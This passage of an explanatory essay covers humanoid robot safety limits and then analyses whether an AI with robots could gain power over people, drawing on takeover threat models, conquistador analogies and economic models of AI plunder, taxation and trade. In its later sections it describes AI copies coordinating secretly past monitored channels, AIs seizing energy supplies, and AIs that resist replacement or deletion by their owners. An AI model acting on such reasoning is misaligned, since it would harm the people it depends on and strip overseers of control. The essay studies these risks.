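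The rules also limit pressure, because the same force does more damage when it acts on a smaller area. In a collision-testing protocol from the European robot-safety project COVR, the real robot runs into a spring-mounted force sensor covered with pressure-sensitive foil. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) requires the robot to carry the same tool and workpiece as it will on the job. A robot that passes with an empty hand might fail when holding a screwdriver.

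### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Speed limits work best if someone can also stop the machine. On a robot arm fixed to the floor, the emergency button cuts the power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A humanoid falls when its power is cut, because its weight sits high above two small feet and its motors have to make constant small corrections to keep it upright.

The fall can do more harm than the button was meant to prevent. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 90 cm releases about 700 joules, or about 450 times what the chest limit allows. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even a small part would exceed the limit. A woman who presses the button while the robot is helping her out of the bath could bring it down on top of her. She would then have good reason not to use the off switch that Pettit's account of freedom requires.

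Engineers therefore replace the power cut with a controlled stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one in which pressing the button starts a separate program that brings the robot to a stable stand, with both feet flat on the ground and its arms raised at its sides. This works only from some positions. A robot standing at a sink can stop almost at once, but one in mid-stride may be unable to stop without falling. The paper's monitor learns which positions allow a safe stop, so that the robot can avoid the others.

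That approach assumes that a robot should always be able to stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) covers cases where it can't, for example during a fast run or a sharp turn. Forcing an upright stop may then be worse than a controlled fall, so the system estimates whether stopping is still possible and switches to a controlled fall if it isn't. In a simulation of Unitree's small G1 humanoid, the robot came to a stable stand in 96.4% of 179,650 trials, which started from recorded human movements unlike those in its training. It failed in the other 6,500 or so, and the real floors in a flat would probably cause more failures.

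Factory rules don't fit this kind of stop well. In a standard design, the emergency button removes power immediately, which is known as Stop Category 0. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares this with a humanoid's workplace whose designers chose instead to have the robot halt on its feet with the power on. They compare the result with Stop Category 1, a controlled stop under power, but don't call it that because the certified part of the system ends where the robot's own balancing begins. An inspector can confirm that the button sends the signal, but whether the robot then stands or falls depends on software that no machinery standard yet covers.

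### The standard that is on its way

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, on legs or on wheels. It is now a committee draft. Existing standards leave these robots out. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in factories.

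Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that sits on the working group. If the group keeps to that timetable, the standard will come out around the middle of 2028. A second part, on installing such robots for particular jobs, will follow separately.

Neither part will help the woman in the flat. The draft applies only where the public can't freely enter, and it excludes household robots. It also excludes robots that travel entirely under an operator's control, as most of those in the Beijing half-marathon did. Judging by its published scope, ISO 10218, which contains the contact limits, appears to exclude consumer products too. Robots in homes come under ISO 13482 and a newer standard, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, which BSI published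 as a draft in January 2026.

This order of work is understandable, since most humanoids will probably go to factories first. But factory workers are usually healthy adults with training and a supervisor nearby, while the people with the most reason to want a humanoid at home are old or disabled, often alone, and much easier to hurt.

### Injuries so far, and the Figure AI lawsuit

Robots have killed people at work for decades without being seen as taking over. In 1979 a machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, later counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. That is fewer than two a year, compared with about 5,000 workplace deaths a year from all causes. Most of the 41 deaths involved a robot that was fixed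 in place and hit someone while moving under its own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance.

The number is low largely because factories used fences to keep people away from powerful robot arms for most of that period. Workers died mainly when they had to go inside the fences. A humanoid in a kitchen has no fence around it, and too few humanoids have worked close to people for their injury record to show how safe they are.

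The most serious public allegation about a humanoid's force comes from a lawsuit against the American robot company Figure AI. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns. He had tested how hard its F.02 robot could hit. According to Futurism, Gruendel alleges in the suit that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and that its blows measured twenty times the threshold of pain. Robotics and Automation News (2025) adds that the force was reportedly more than double what it takes to break an adult skull.

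The suit also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, but Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports a quarter of an inch. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

The claim about force comes from a dismissed employee's complaint, which the company disputes, rather than from a test report. It is still plausible, because a heavy machine with fast arms can easily hit hard. People can fracture skulls too, so the claim doesn't show that the robot is stronger than a human being. It is worrying because a robot could strike that hard by mistake during an ordinary task, such as reaching for milk.

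In the contact formula, force is proportional to speed. If the lawsuit's pain threshold is close to ISO's limit, the F.02 would have to move at roughly a twentieth of its tested speed to comply, unless Figure made the arm lighter or padded it.

### What force limits cost, and what they leave out

The main drawback of limiting a robot's force is that the robot must move slowly, and it may be slower than the people it works beside. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates that two common industrial arms may move at only 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second where they could trap a worker's hand. The slower arm would take nearly eight seconds to move a metre, compared with about 1.3 seconds at 0.75 metres per second, the tool speed in COVR's worked example.

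Sensors can recover some of the lost time. A robot that detects people reliably can move quickly while nobody is near and slow down when someone approaches. This works better in a warehouse than in a bathroom, where the person is always near. It also keeps the robot slow when speed would be most useful. If a woman loses her balance in the hall, she may hit the floor within about a second, and a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second would cover only 40 cm in that time.

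Strength is a harder problem because a robot that can lift a person can also crush her. Lifting a woman who weighs 60 kg takes about 590 N, more than four times the steady force that ISO/TS 15066 allows against a chest. A care robot can spread that force over two arms and a broad area of her back and thighs, and she has agreed to be lifted. But the robot needs motors strong enough to injure her, so limiting their strength can't protect her. Its software has to allow high force when it lifts her and keep the force low in other contact.

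The limits were also never meant to restrain a robot that someone uses as a weapon. COVR's protocol covers contact that happens by accident, through a failure or through misuse that the installer could foresee, which typically excludes malicious mischief. That is reasonable for a factory, but a buyer can learn very little from compliance with the standard about what the robot could do under the control of a burglar, an abusive relative or a hostile government. The force and speed limits in COVR's example are settings in the arm's safety configuration, so anyone who can change the settings can change the limits. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, which should make this harder for an outsider but would do much less to stop an owner.

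Contact limits also don't stop a robot from getting its way without hurting anyone. For example, a robot standing still in a doorway complies with every limit because its speed is zero. A robot with motors too weak to hurt someone would be easier to push aside, but it couldn't lift a person out of the bath.

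## Whether strength or intelligence decides who is in charge

An unarmed person could not push a chimpanzee out of a doorway, just as the woman in the flat could not push the robot. Pound for pound, chimpanzee muscle produces about 50% more force or power than human muscle, according to *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*. Tests in the 1920s suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men of the same weight, but *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* advises scepticism, because the methods were poor and later researchers did not get the same result. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* reports a more recent experiment in which 42 people, five chimpanzees and six macaques pulled a handle to raise weights. The people, some of them university basketball players or professional climbers,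 did barely half as well as the animals. *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on that work, points out that the animals were pulling for food and that the apparatus may have suited their bodies better.

Despite this strength, chimpanzees are endangered, and their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. Stuart Russell, who devised the example of the coffee-fetching robot, used a similar case as a warning in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), writing that if gorillas had accidentally created human beings, they would probably wish they hadn't.

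Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains the reasoning behind such comparisons. Like Warwick, he starts from the premise that people control the fate of the apes because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Warwick concluded that machines would inevitably take over, but Russell and Carlsmith conclude only that people should be very careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves.

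### What a clever person can do alone

Carlsmith calls the ape argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A person without tools or education would probably cope worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power may therefore come more from culture, cooperation and accumulated technology than from individual intelligence. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

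The timing of human dominance supports the point about culture. People have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they were little threat to chimpanzees as a species. Chimpanzees came under serious threat only in the last century or two, when people had guns, chainsaws, roads and a much larger population. Human brains had hardly changed, so they alone can't explain the difference.

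But culture and intelligence overlap as explanations. Carlsmith counts learning, communicating and cooperating among the abilities that make up intelligence, and a species needs a good deal of all three before it can accumulate knowledge. Once knowledge has accumulated, what people can achieve depends heavily on when and where they were born.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, compares two imaginary people, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Grace infers that a machine only as clever as one person would gain almost nothing from its intelligence alone. It would also need humanity's stock of knowledge and a society willing to deal with it. Today's AI models have already absorbed much of that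 knowledge by training on the internet. Society's cooperation is less certain, because people can choose whether to employ a machine, believe it or let it own anything.

### Swedish chief executives

If intelligence alone decided who was in charge among people, the heads of large companies would be among the cleverest people in their countries. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) tests this with records from the military in Sweden, which used to examine almost every Swedish man at 18. The sample covers 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

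The records contain each man's height and his score on a cognitive test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. They also contain a psychologist's rating, based on an interview, of qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. Adams and colleagues calculated how much each trait contributed to predicting who became a chief executive. They also looked at where the median head of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) ranked among all the men.

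| Trait at 18 | Share of men ranking below the median large-company chief executive | Weight in predicting who became a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Psychologist's rating | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | – |

These executives were cleverer than average, but about one man in six was cleverer than the median executive. They scored about the same on cognitive tests as doctors, lawyers and engineers, and fewer than a fifth of the executives were in the top 5%. The psychologist's rating mattered nearly twice as much as the cognitive score, perhaps because running a company mostly means getting other people to do things. Height mattered least, but an extra centimetre still raised a man's chances about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point.

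Even together, the three traits only weakly predict who becomes chief executive of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them were in management, more than 100 times the number who ran large companies, so a preference for other careers can't be the main reason so few reached the top. The traits also account for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives receive. Adams and colleagues conclude that a good mix of traits may be necessary for reaching the top but is not sufficient.

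An heir can also come to run a company because the family owns it, without being more intelligent than the other candidates. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the heads of companies outside family control.

### Grace's argument and the size of the gap

Like Whitby, Grace doubts premise 2, that superiority brings the upper hand. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn more than people of average intelligence, but only by very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than their voters. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and elephants do not rule gnats. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI system may start with none of them. Grace sees no reason to assume that greater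 intelligence would eventually make up for lacking them.

The reply to Whitby was that people are too alike in intelligence to show what a much larger gap would do, and it applies here too. Grace answers that people differ a great deal in some skills, such as chess. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 10^(*d*/400) points for each point the opponent scores. Grace puts the best and worst players about 2,000 points apart, which gives an expected score ratio of 100,000 to 1. The gap between random moves and amateur play may be no greater. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world champion level until 1997.

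This answers the claim that people are nearly identical, but the example also supports the other side. In chess, a player with a lead that large practically always wins. The lead gives a grandmaster no power over other people because chess is a small part of life and a beaten opponent can go home. The machines people fear would have a comparable lead in planning, persuasion and weapons design. The Swedish records can't show what such a lead would do, because nobody in them had one. Recent AI systems have also moved through the range of human ability in mathematics and programming much faster than chess programs did in chess.

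A better objection from Grace is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and even a superb forecaster can't predict the weather many months ahead, because tiny disturbances grow too quickly. If politics is more like the weather than like chess, a superintelligence's plans would often fail for the same reasons as everyone else's. Grace guesses that many fields leave a lot of room to exceed human ability, but nobody has measured how much there is in the skills that bring power.

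### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Small groups have sometimes gained power over millions of people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, examines three cases in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. The conquistadors succeeded although they were nowhere near as strong as the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explains that he was arguing against the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over, which would require almost godlike abilities if it started in one laboratory with very few resources.

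Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Most of the rest were local people, including many of the Aztecs' own subjects, and the defenders were also dying of smallpox and hunger. The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), stresses the role of Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

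The historian Camilla Townsend gives technology more of the credit in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). On open ground, steel armour, crossbows and horses made the Spaniards nearly invincible. They did much worse in narrow places, and lost between 400 and 600 men when the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan along its causeways. Townsend accepts that Cortés would have lost without local allies, but argues that technology kept them on his side. The allies saw him burn villages that opposed him and saw ships bring more men, horses and gunpowder. Townsend doesn't think disease decided the outcome, since it weakened the allies too.

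At the end of June 1521, during the siege, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them, and tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. They returned within weeks. Restall links their return to the defenders' retreat into one district of the city, and Townsend links it to a ship that had just brought powder and crossbows. On either account, the allies sided with whoever looked likely to win. This suggests that a lead in weapons, though it could not have defeated an empire by itself, was enough to change which side thousands of other people thought it was safe to support.

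Townsend attributes the Spaniards' victory over the Aztecs to technology, and not at all to greater intelligence. Following the biologist Jared Diamond, she traces that technology to Eurasia's protein-rich crops, which let people there farm full-time much earlier than in the Americas. The Aztecs quickly turned captured lances against the Spaniards, but they had no ships that could cross an ocean and no printed books that would have told them who the strangers were.

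Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. On 16 November 1532, 168 Spaniards ambushed and seized the Inca king Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* attributes the wider conquest to local alliances, disease and an Inca civil war as well as superior technology. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire*, Atahualpa had just won that war after fighting his brother for six years, and his father had died in an epidemic that arrived before the Spaniards. *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (Pringle, 2010) describes a study of skeletons from cemeteries near Lima, which suggests that Andean people fought for the Spaniards too, perhaps in large numbers.

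Kokotajlo's third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, is useful because disease did not help the Portuguese around the Indian Ocean, where people had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and captured several ports that controlled the region's trade. But holding ports is much easier than ruling the empires behind them, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. Some small expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and four of them eventually reached Mexico alive.

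So Kokotajlo is right that a small party doesn't have to outmatch everyone else combined, but the danger in these cases came from a newcomer whom others found useful. Carballo explains that central Mexican powers usually taxed the cities they defeated and let them run their own affairs, so Spain's allies did not expect the direct rule that followed. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy, but the Spaniards they had helped ended up in charge. A government that used a very capable AI to defeat its rivals could make the same mistake.

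### Thinking faster

Speed helps only if each action achieves something. Townsend notes that the Aztecs and their neighbours could shoot arrows six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun. This did them little good, because the arrows rarely got through steel armour.

Machines could have a far larger lead in speed of thought. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Thinking won't speed up by the same factor, because a single step of reasoning takes a computer an enormous number of cycles. But even a machine that thought only 100 times as fast as a military planner would do 200 days of thinking in a weekend. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that fast reactions, a complete memory and superior planning would make AI risky enough without the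 more exotic powers of science fiction.

A fast thinker saves time only on the part of a job that is thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction *s* of the time, and a machine does it *k* times as fast, the whole job is done 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, and eight of those years are for waiting to see what happens to patients. A machine that did the thinking instantly would still need eight years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. If writing a program is 95% thinking, a machine that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it about 17 times as fast. Grace likewise expects science to advance very quickly only where thinking is the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine.

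In a contest, a fast thinker can also act before its opponent understands what is happening. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, while human traders struggled to find out why. A futures exchange in Chicago then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The programs were far faster than any person, but the exchange could pause trading because it ran the market. A general facing an enemy with faster machines has no such power to pause the fighting.

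Robots are also limited by how long physical processes take. The robot in the flat could plan its route to the kitchen in a thousandth of a second, but it would still have to walk there and wait as long as anyone else for the kettle to boil.

### Copies that work together

Building the first atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, and Grace points out that the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, didn't make it quick. A single machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore be no match for a whole society. Unlike von Neumann, though, a machine can be copied. If a company ran 10,000 copies of a machine as capable as a good engineer and ten times as fast, and they worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, they would do the work of about 420,000 engineers. They would still have to wait for materials such as uranium, and they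 might all make the same mistakes because they had the same training.

The Swedish records compare individuals, so they are less reassuring about robots whose skills can be copied. A human expert needs decades of training, and most of that expertise is lost when the expert dies. If one robot learns to repair a pump, its software can be copied to every robot of the same design that evening. Grace accepts that the total amount of machine thinking matters more than how clever any one machine is, and expects advanced AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

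Having many copies helps only if they cooperate. Cortés's allies left after one bad battle, and armies put great effort into preventing such desertions. Copies of one program might be more loyal to each other, but the same software doesn't guarantee the same aim. Two copies negotiating the sale of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller, would aim for different prices. If each copy's main aim is to keep *itself* running, they would compete when charging points are scarce. Copies plotting against people would also have to coordinate secretly, perhaps over channels that people monitor.

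Grace observes that large companies already pursue profit and seek power with abilities that no individual has, and that people mostly keep them under control. Carlsmith answers that companies are made up of people, whose abilities and values limit what the company does. That limit could disappear for a company staffed entirely by copies of an AI, as it could for a ruler with robot soldiers.

Strength gives a party the upper hand only over those within its reach, and only until they get help. A chimpanzee is stronger than its zookeeper, but the keeper has the key, the food and colleagues with a dart gun, and the chimpanzee can't get any of these. Intelligence brings power when it comes with such resources, or with the ability to persuade others to hand them over. Today AI systems depend on people for nearly all of their resources, including the electricity and chips needed to run each extra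 copy.

Robots' bodies could therefore matter mainly because they would let an AI do without human workers. Cortés needed the help of tens of thousands of people, who could leave. An AI without robots would also need people to mine metal, mend power lines and guard buildings. A large number of reliable robots could do that work even if each was weaker and slower than a human worker, provided that other robots could build and repair them. People could then no longer stop the machines by refusing to work.

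## Whether a stronger party does better by taking or by trading

An AI that no longer needed human workers might still leave people alone, or even pay them. Hume thought the strong would have no reason to be just towards people who could never resist them. Several economists and legal scholars have looked for exceptions by assuming a machine that pursues only its own goal and asking when robbing people would be a bad way to reach it.

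### The jungle economy

Economics textbooks usually start with people who own things and exchange them. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, replaced ownership with strength. In their jungle, everyone's rank in strength is known, and a stronger person can take whatever a weaker one holds. The economy reaches equilibrium when nobody wants anything they are able to take.

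Suppose four people share an island with four houses, and each can live in only one. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest chooses from the other three, and so on until the weakest gets the last one. Economists call this outcome efficient because no reshuffle could make one islander better off without making another worse off. Markets have the same property, and Rubinstein wanted students to notice that this is a weak argument for markets. He calls the article a rhetorical exercise and does not recommend letting the strong take what they want.

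The weakest islander has a house only because the strongest has no use for a second one. In their model, Piccione and Rubinstein limit what each person can consume, and they point out that without this limit the strongest would get everything.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) makes Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, whose only goal is to make paperclips, the strongest agent in the jungle. If the AI is stronger than every human being and can always turn more resources into more paperclips, it takes everything. The second condition matters because paperclips currently need wire and machinery, and an AI that could use nothing else would leave farmland alone. But Gans expects a superintelligence to invest in ways to use more kinds of material.

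The result also assumes that using force takes no resources, that the weak cannot form alliances, and that the stock of goods is fixed, so robbing people does not discourage them from making more. In the original model a strong agent could rob only one weaker agent at a time, but Gans lets the AI rob everyone at once, following *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* (Houba, Luttens and Weikard, 2017).

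The result depends largely on the assumptions that force uses no resources and that alliances are banned. Suppose five villages each hold 10 tonnes of grain. Raising enough force to rob the weakest takes 2 tonnes, and the extra force to rob each of the others takes a further 5, 9, 15 and 24 tonnes. A robber who thinks only of grain stops after three villages, since robbing the fourth would use 15 tonnes and yield 10. If the villages defend one another, the robber has to overcome all five at once, using 55 tonnes to gain 50, and does better not to attack. But if new weapons halve the grain needed, even the alliance is worth attacking.

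Gans also considers the case where gaining power uses up resources, and finds that the AI still takes everything if each addition to its power brings in more than it uses up. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a later version of *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, note that rank and persuasive speech can move goods from one person to another, so force here need not mean violence.

Gans then argues that a paperclip AI might choose to stay weak. The argument assumes that an AI can gain power only by building a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take its maker's resources too. A clever paperclip AI would foresee this, so it would not build the specialist and would buy the wire it needs. Gans accepts that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. The argument also doesn't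 cover an AI that people make powerful from the start, such as one that runs an army.

### Plunder or a steady tax

The jungle model's least realistic assumption is its fixed stock of goods, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models this with people who mine zinc and a superintelligence that wants the zinc but gives no weight to their welfare. The superintelligence buys the zinc as long as a government can punish theft and punishing it costs people less than tolerating it. If punishment costs more, people tolerate the theft, much as shops tolerate some shoplifting.

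Now suppose that no government can punish the machine and people cannot get away from it. Each year it can do one of three things:

- **Trade:** it pays the market price for the zinc.
- **Steal:** it takes all the zinc, and from then on people have little reason to mine more.
- **Tax:** it takes part of the zinc without paying, but leaves enough to make mining worthwhile.

In Thompson's model, a machine this strong never trades, because it can get its zinc through taxes and give nothing in return. It chooses between taking everything once and taking something every year.

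Suppose the machine can either seize 100 tonnes now and get nothing afterwards, or tax the miners 10 tonnes a year forever, starting now. The choice depends on its discount factor *δ*, the value it places today on a tonne it will get next year. The tax is worth 10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − *δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, the tax is worth 100 and the machine is indifferent. If *δ* is 0.95, the tax is worth 200 and the machine leaves the miners in business. If *δ* is 0.8, the tax is worth 50 and the machine plunders.

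If plunder brings in *S* at first and *s* in each later year, and the tax brings in *T* every year, the machine prefers the tax when *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with lasting control of a country benefits from its prosperity. Such a ruler may limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, because people who trust the limit will produce more.

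Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. That conclusion seems hasty, because the machine also has to allow for losing its position. If it sees a 15% chance each year that a rival will destroy it or people will switch it off, its discount factor cannot be above 0.85, and in the example it plunders. The danger of being overthrown is probably greatest just after a machine becomes strong enough to plunder. Some safety researchers want AIs that care only about the near future, because these would have less reason to gather power. Thompson usefully warns that such an AI, if it gained power anyway, would be the most likely to plunder.

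Even the patient machine's restraint is fairly grim. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to a machine that enslaves people, and that such a machine would give them food, schooling and medical care if these raised their output. It would avoid pointless cruelty. But the woman in her eighties who lives with a care robot produces no output, so a master who looked only at output would have no reason to feed her unless her hunger made her daughter work less hard.

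### Rivals, exits and withheld work

People are better off if they can leave. Suppose several equally strong machines each control a territory, and people can move their mining between territories. A machine that steals everything then loses part of its future income to a neighbour that takes less. The formula is the same as for taxation, except that *s* is now what the machine collects after some people have left. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which machines compete by stealing less from people.

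This protection is only as good as the best place people can move to. Moving does not help much if every neighbour takes half, and machines could agree not to compete. People also cannot take a field or a mine with them when they leave, and those without savings may be unable to leave.

Thompson's hardest case is a machine that will meet people only once and so has no stake in their future. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves very little to steal. If the machine wants more, it has to pay in advance. The economist Peter Leeson described traders in precolonial west central Africa who dealt with bandits on credit this way. If leaving people alone is worth 6 to the machine and a later delivery is worth 10, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor over the wait is at least 0.6.

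People can withhold next year's harvest, but not the land, houses and power stations that already exist. A machine strong enough to steal might also be strong enough to force people to work, a possibility that Thompson's one-off encounter leaves out.

Thompson concludes that complete plunder requires three conditions: people cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is impatient. Robots could also make a patient machine choose plunder. In the tax example, suppose robots could dig 12 tonnes a year from the mines after the machine seized them, while a tax would bring in 10. By the formula, the machine would prefer the tax only if its discount factor were above 1, so a machine that values the future no more than the present seizes the mines however patient it is. Thompson avoids this result by assuming that plunder always reduces later income below what a tax would bring.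 That assumption holds only if human labour stays valuable to machines that work better than people, and Thompson defends it with comparative advantage.

### Why a better worker may hire a worse one

A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up least to make it, even when someone else makes everything faster. Suppose that a robot and a person can each spend a day making medicine or cleaning solar panels:

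| | Doses of medicine in a day | Panels cleaned in a day | Doses given up for each panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The robot is 100 times as good as the person at making medicine and 10 times as good at cleaning panels. But in the time it takes to clean one panel, it could make 5 doses of medicine. If it gives the person 2 doses for each panel, the person can clean two panels in a day and earn 4 doses, instead of making only 1. The robot gives up 4 doses to get two clean panels, instead of the 10 it could have made in the time it would take to clean them itself. Both are better off trading, even though the robot is better at both jobs.

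The argument still holds as machines improve, which makes it the best reply to the claim that people will have nothing to offer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies on it heavily, giving the example of an AI that wants to find prime numbers and hires people to look after its servers because doing the maintenance itself would take computing time away from the search.

### A wage too small to live on

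Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but not the size of that gain. In the example, the robot will never pay more than 5 doses a panel, because above that price it would do better to clean the panel itself. The person, who cleans two panels a day, can therefore earn at most 10 doses. If food and rent cost 12 doses a day, the person cannot live on these earnings, even though both parties gain from the trade. If an upgrade let the robot clean 100 panels a day but make medicine no faster, a clean panel would be worth only 1 dose to it, and the person could earn at most 2 doses a day.

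Something like this happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in about 1915 to roughly 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, and in principle still had a comparative advantage at something, but that work no longer paid for its hay. Unlike horses, people can own land, learn new trades and vote. The comparison is a warning mainly for people who live on their wages.

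Machines that can copy themselves are also unlikely to run short of time the way the robot in the example does. Salib and Goldstein expect them to run short of something else, probably computer chips or energy, and the incentive to trade depends on which. People don't need chips to live, so a machine short of chips could pay them in food and electricity to do work that would otherwise tie up its processors. But a machine short of energy would be competing with people for something they do need. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

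The stronger party might not need to seize anything, because it could outbid people. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Even in a cloudy country, a solar farm of that size produces about 10 kilowatts on average, nearly 100 times the energy a person gets from food. A company with robots to run could therefore offer far more for a wheat field than a farmer could earn from wheat.

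A farmer who owned the field could lease it to the company and live very well, but the people who used to buy her wheat would pay more for bread. Voluntary trade leaves the sellers no worse off, but everyone else who has to buy the same land, fuel or grain pays a higher price. Gans overlooks these buyers in concluding that people cannot be worse off if a paperclip AI gets all its resources by voluntary trade. Hans Moravec expected robotic industries to price people out of existence through such price rises.

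Salib and Goldstein offer two replies. A more capable machine might find new energy sources and end the shortage. People whom robots would not employ could also go on working for one another, since they could not afford to hire machines whose time was worth so much more. This is also why a poor country can trade with a rich one without most of its people losing their jobs. But bakers and builders who work for one another would still need flour, building sites and electricity. Whether they could get them would depend on who owned the land and what the law allowed the owners to sell.

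### Property and contracts for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs some legal rights to make people safer. They begin with AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have somewhat different goals. Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company will want to replace it with one that serves the company better, and courts and police will support the company. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and to disable anyone who might help the company.

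They describe the conflict as a game between AIs and people, in which each side may attack the other or ignore it. The numbers are only illustrative:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI gets more by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

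Salib and Goldstein show that giving the AI a right not to be deleted would prevent a war only with some payoffs. People would go on making the AI work for them, but treat it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If there is 5,000 to divide, people can give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500, but if there is only 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because people could gain by withdrawing their concessions later.

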